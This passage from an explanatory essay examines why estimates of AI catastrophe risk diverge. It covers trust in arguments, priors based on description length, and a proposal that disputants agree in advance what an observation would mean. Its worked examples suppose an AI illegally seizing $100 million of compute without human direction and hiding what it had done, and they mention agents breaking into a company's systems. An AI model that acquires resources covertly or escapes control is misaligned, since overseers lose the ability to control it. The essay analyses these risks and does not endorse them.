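The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. An argument can also fail because its background theory is inadequate or its model leaves out something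 important, even if every calculation is correct.

Ord and colleagues were writing about very low estimates, but the formula applies to alarming arguments too. Suppose two people would put the risk from AI at 0.1% if they ignored a certain argument, and agree that the argument would imply a 50% risk if it were sound. One trusts it 1% and the other trusts it 30%:

- 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.6%
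- 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 0.1% = 15%

Two people can understand the argument equally well and have the same fallback estimate, yet reach final estimates that differ by a factor of 25. Explaining the argument again will narrow the gap only if it changes how much they trust it.

Small disagreements about each step of an argument can produce a large disagreement about the whole argument. If an argument has eight independent steps, someone who gives each step an 86% chance of being right will give the whole argument about a 30% chance. Someone who gives each step 56% will give the whole argument about 1%. Neither person would seem unreasonable in a discussion of any single step.

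People can also disagree about whether the arguments for danger are independent. Ord and colleagues note that a second independent argument leaves less room for error. If a worrier sees three independent arguments and gives each only a 10% chance of being sound, there is a 27% chance that at least one is sound. If any sound argument would imply a 50% risk, her estimate is nearly 14%. A doubter may think that all three rest on the same assumption, such as that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own. They could then all fail together, and he would have little reason to go above 5%.

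Reassuring arguments have less effect on someone who starts out worried. She might put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, then hear an argument that would imply 0.1% if it were sound. If she thinks the argument is 30% likely to be sound, and would otherwise stay at 20%, her estimate falls only to 14%. To get down to 1%, she would have to be more than 95% confident in the argument.

The formula should also make people at both extremes less confident. A doubter's 0.1% should rise if he isn't sure of the argument behind it. Yampolskiy's 99.99% would fall to 96% if he gave his own argument a 5% chance of being wrong and put the risk at 20% in that case.

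It is harder to say how much to trust a long argument about the future. The track record of similar arguments should count, but people can choose different comparisons, such as failed predictions of the end of the world or Arrhenius's early calculation of global warming. This is the reference class problem again, applied to arguments instead of technologies.

### Whether the probability is "non-canonical"

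A February 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that even perfect reasoners with unlimited computing power would disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe. Its author calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks lead to about the same figure. The author thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, unlike the chance of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth, for which everyone accepts the same physics and new observations of orbits bear directly on the answer.

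The author first claims that the evidence so far does not distinguish dangerous futures from safe ones. Models that end in disaster and models that end well both fit the history of AI, so their likelihood ratio stays close to 1. The author calls this evidential screening. People who hold a threshold model would agree that this is true of quiet years before the threshold. The author goes further, claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would not change the priors.

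That is true only of models in which the danger is more than a thousand years away. If AI had passed a threshold and then carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of a thousand years without one would be about one in 23,000. The essay defines screening and proves what follows from it, but does not prove that the evidence about AI is screened.

The second claim concerns description languages. The author uses Solomonoff prediction and treats a framework as a programming language, so a future that takes few words to describe in one may take many in another. Suppose the dangerous models imply a 50% risk and the safe models 0.1%, and two people's languages give opposite groups a head start:

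| Head start in bits | Estimate if the language favours dangerous models | Estimate if it favours safe models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 49.8% | 0.3% |

The strongest part of the essay shows that a few bits are enough to produce most of the possible gap, and that averaging over many models doesn't prevent it. But the essay also proves that the length of the program needed to translate one language into the other limits the gap, so strong enough evidence can overcome it. In the bottom row, evidence favouring the safe models by a million to one would bring both people to about 0.1%.

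The author calls the translation cost between rival views of AI "massive" but does not estimate it. The main example is also a poor fit, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree at least partly about what risks are worth taking. Bostrom has compared building AGI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and Yudkowsky answered with a parable about an asteroid. The author concedes in a footnote that Bostrom did not defend a particular probability of doom and worked through values from 1% to 99%.

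The third claim is that new observations can widen a disagreement as well as narrow it. If a new model discovers many unknown security flaws, this is a sign under one framework that AI is escaping control, and under another a warning that will prompt governments to act. The author models the gap between two people as a random walk. Suppose the gap is eight bits, roughly the one between Ana and Ben, and each observation changes it by one bit. If every observation narrows the gap, it closes after eight observations. If 40% of observations widen it, closing it takes 40 on average, and if 49% do, it takes 400. If 60% widen it, there is only a 4% chance that it will ever close.

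The arithmetic is sound, but the author assumes the random walk instead of deriving it from how Bayesians learn, and the assumption fits badly with the rest of the essay. The limit that translation between the languages sets on the gap holds after any amount of evidence, so the gap cannot drift without end. And since each language gives some weight to every computable model, neither person rules out a model that the other thinks possible. This is the condition under which Blackwell and Dubins's theorem leads people to expect agreement. In a footnote, the author appeals to Nielsen and Stewart to get permanent polarisation. The footnote's argument supposes that each framework gives exactly zero probability to the other's account of how catastrophe happens, but hardly anyone in the AI dispute needs to be that dogmatic.

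The essay adds a separate argument about definitions. If catastrophe means a permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can prove that one has happened, because humanity might recover later. Any program that sorts simulated futures into doomed and safe must eventually stop, so it will misclassify some. However, the guaranteed minimum error is tiny, on the order of one in 10^300 for a program 1,000 bits long. The argument also doesn't apply to questions with a deadline, such as whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

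In the comments, one reader imagined a planet that no meteor had ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon approaching. The reader argued that they could surely predict the result from physics. The author agreed, because everyone accepts the mechanism of a meteor impact, whereas people disagree about the mechanism of an AI catastrophe.

The reader also argued that the world already contains plenty of relevant evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, which doubters and worriers constantly cite. The reader added that a perfect reasoner could even simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence. The author answered that unlimited computing power cannot replace evidence that favours one hypothesis over another, and that no amount of thought about the present will separate two hypotheses that predict it equally well.

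That answer is correct as a conditional, but its force depends on whether the condition holds. Doubters and worriers do make different predictions about how fast AI will progress, as the 2022 tournament showed. But the available evidence about what powerful AI would do once it existed may be nearly as weak as the author thinks. The essay makes a more convincing case that the evidence is weak now than that it can never improve.

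People have to work with imprecise and disputed estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to consult when they warned against its launch.

### Agreeing in advance what an observation would mean

As a remedy, the essay proposes that people who disagree identify an observable event that must come before any catastrophe, and agree beforehand whether it should raise or lower their estimates. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of computing resources illegally and without human direction.

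Suppose Ana and Ben agree that no AI catastrophe can happen without such a theft coming first. Ana thinks a theft has a 1% chance of happening and would lead to catastrophe 10% of the time, so she puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. Ben thinks a theft has a 40% chance of happening and would lead to catastrophe half the time, so he puts it at 20%. If a theft happens, Ana moves to 10% and Ben to 50%. The ratio between their estimates shrinks from 200 to 5, although the gap in percentage points roughly doubles. If they somehow learn that a theft will never happen, both move to zero and no longer disagree.

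If Ben spreads his 40% chance of a theft evenly over 20 years, one year without a theft lowers his estimate of catastrophe only from 20% to 19.4%. He may also doubt that a theft must come first, since a capable AI might acquire resources legally or hide what it had done. With each such possibility, the absence of a theft should reassure him less.

The 2023 adversarial collaboration came close to testing this remedy, because its participants stated in advance how the answers to the most promising questions would change their estimates. Even the answer to the best question would have reduced their disagreement only slightly, and the worried participants did not all agree on whether a positive answer should raise or lower their estimates.

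The remedy is still useful, because people who write down their expected changes will find it harder to reinterpret an event afterwards. If more of them had done so before July 2026, it would be easier to tell who should have changed their mind after the attack on Hugging Face. But people who disagree about how society responds to warnings would have expected to change their estimates in opposite directions if agents broke into another company's systems, so that would have been a poor event for them to choose.

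Such people would do better to agree about the response itself. The divided pair in the example both accept that the risk after an incident is 5% with a good response and 40% without one, so they need only settle in advance what would count as a good response and how long to wait for it. They could name, for example, a legal restriction on releasing AI systems, which forecasters in 2026 thought as likely as not by 2030. Agreeing on such a test would do much less to bring together people who disagree about whether engineers can control an advanced AI at all.
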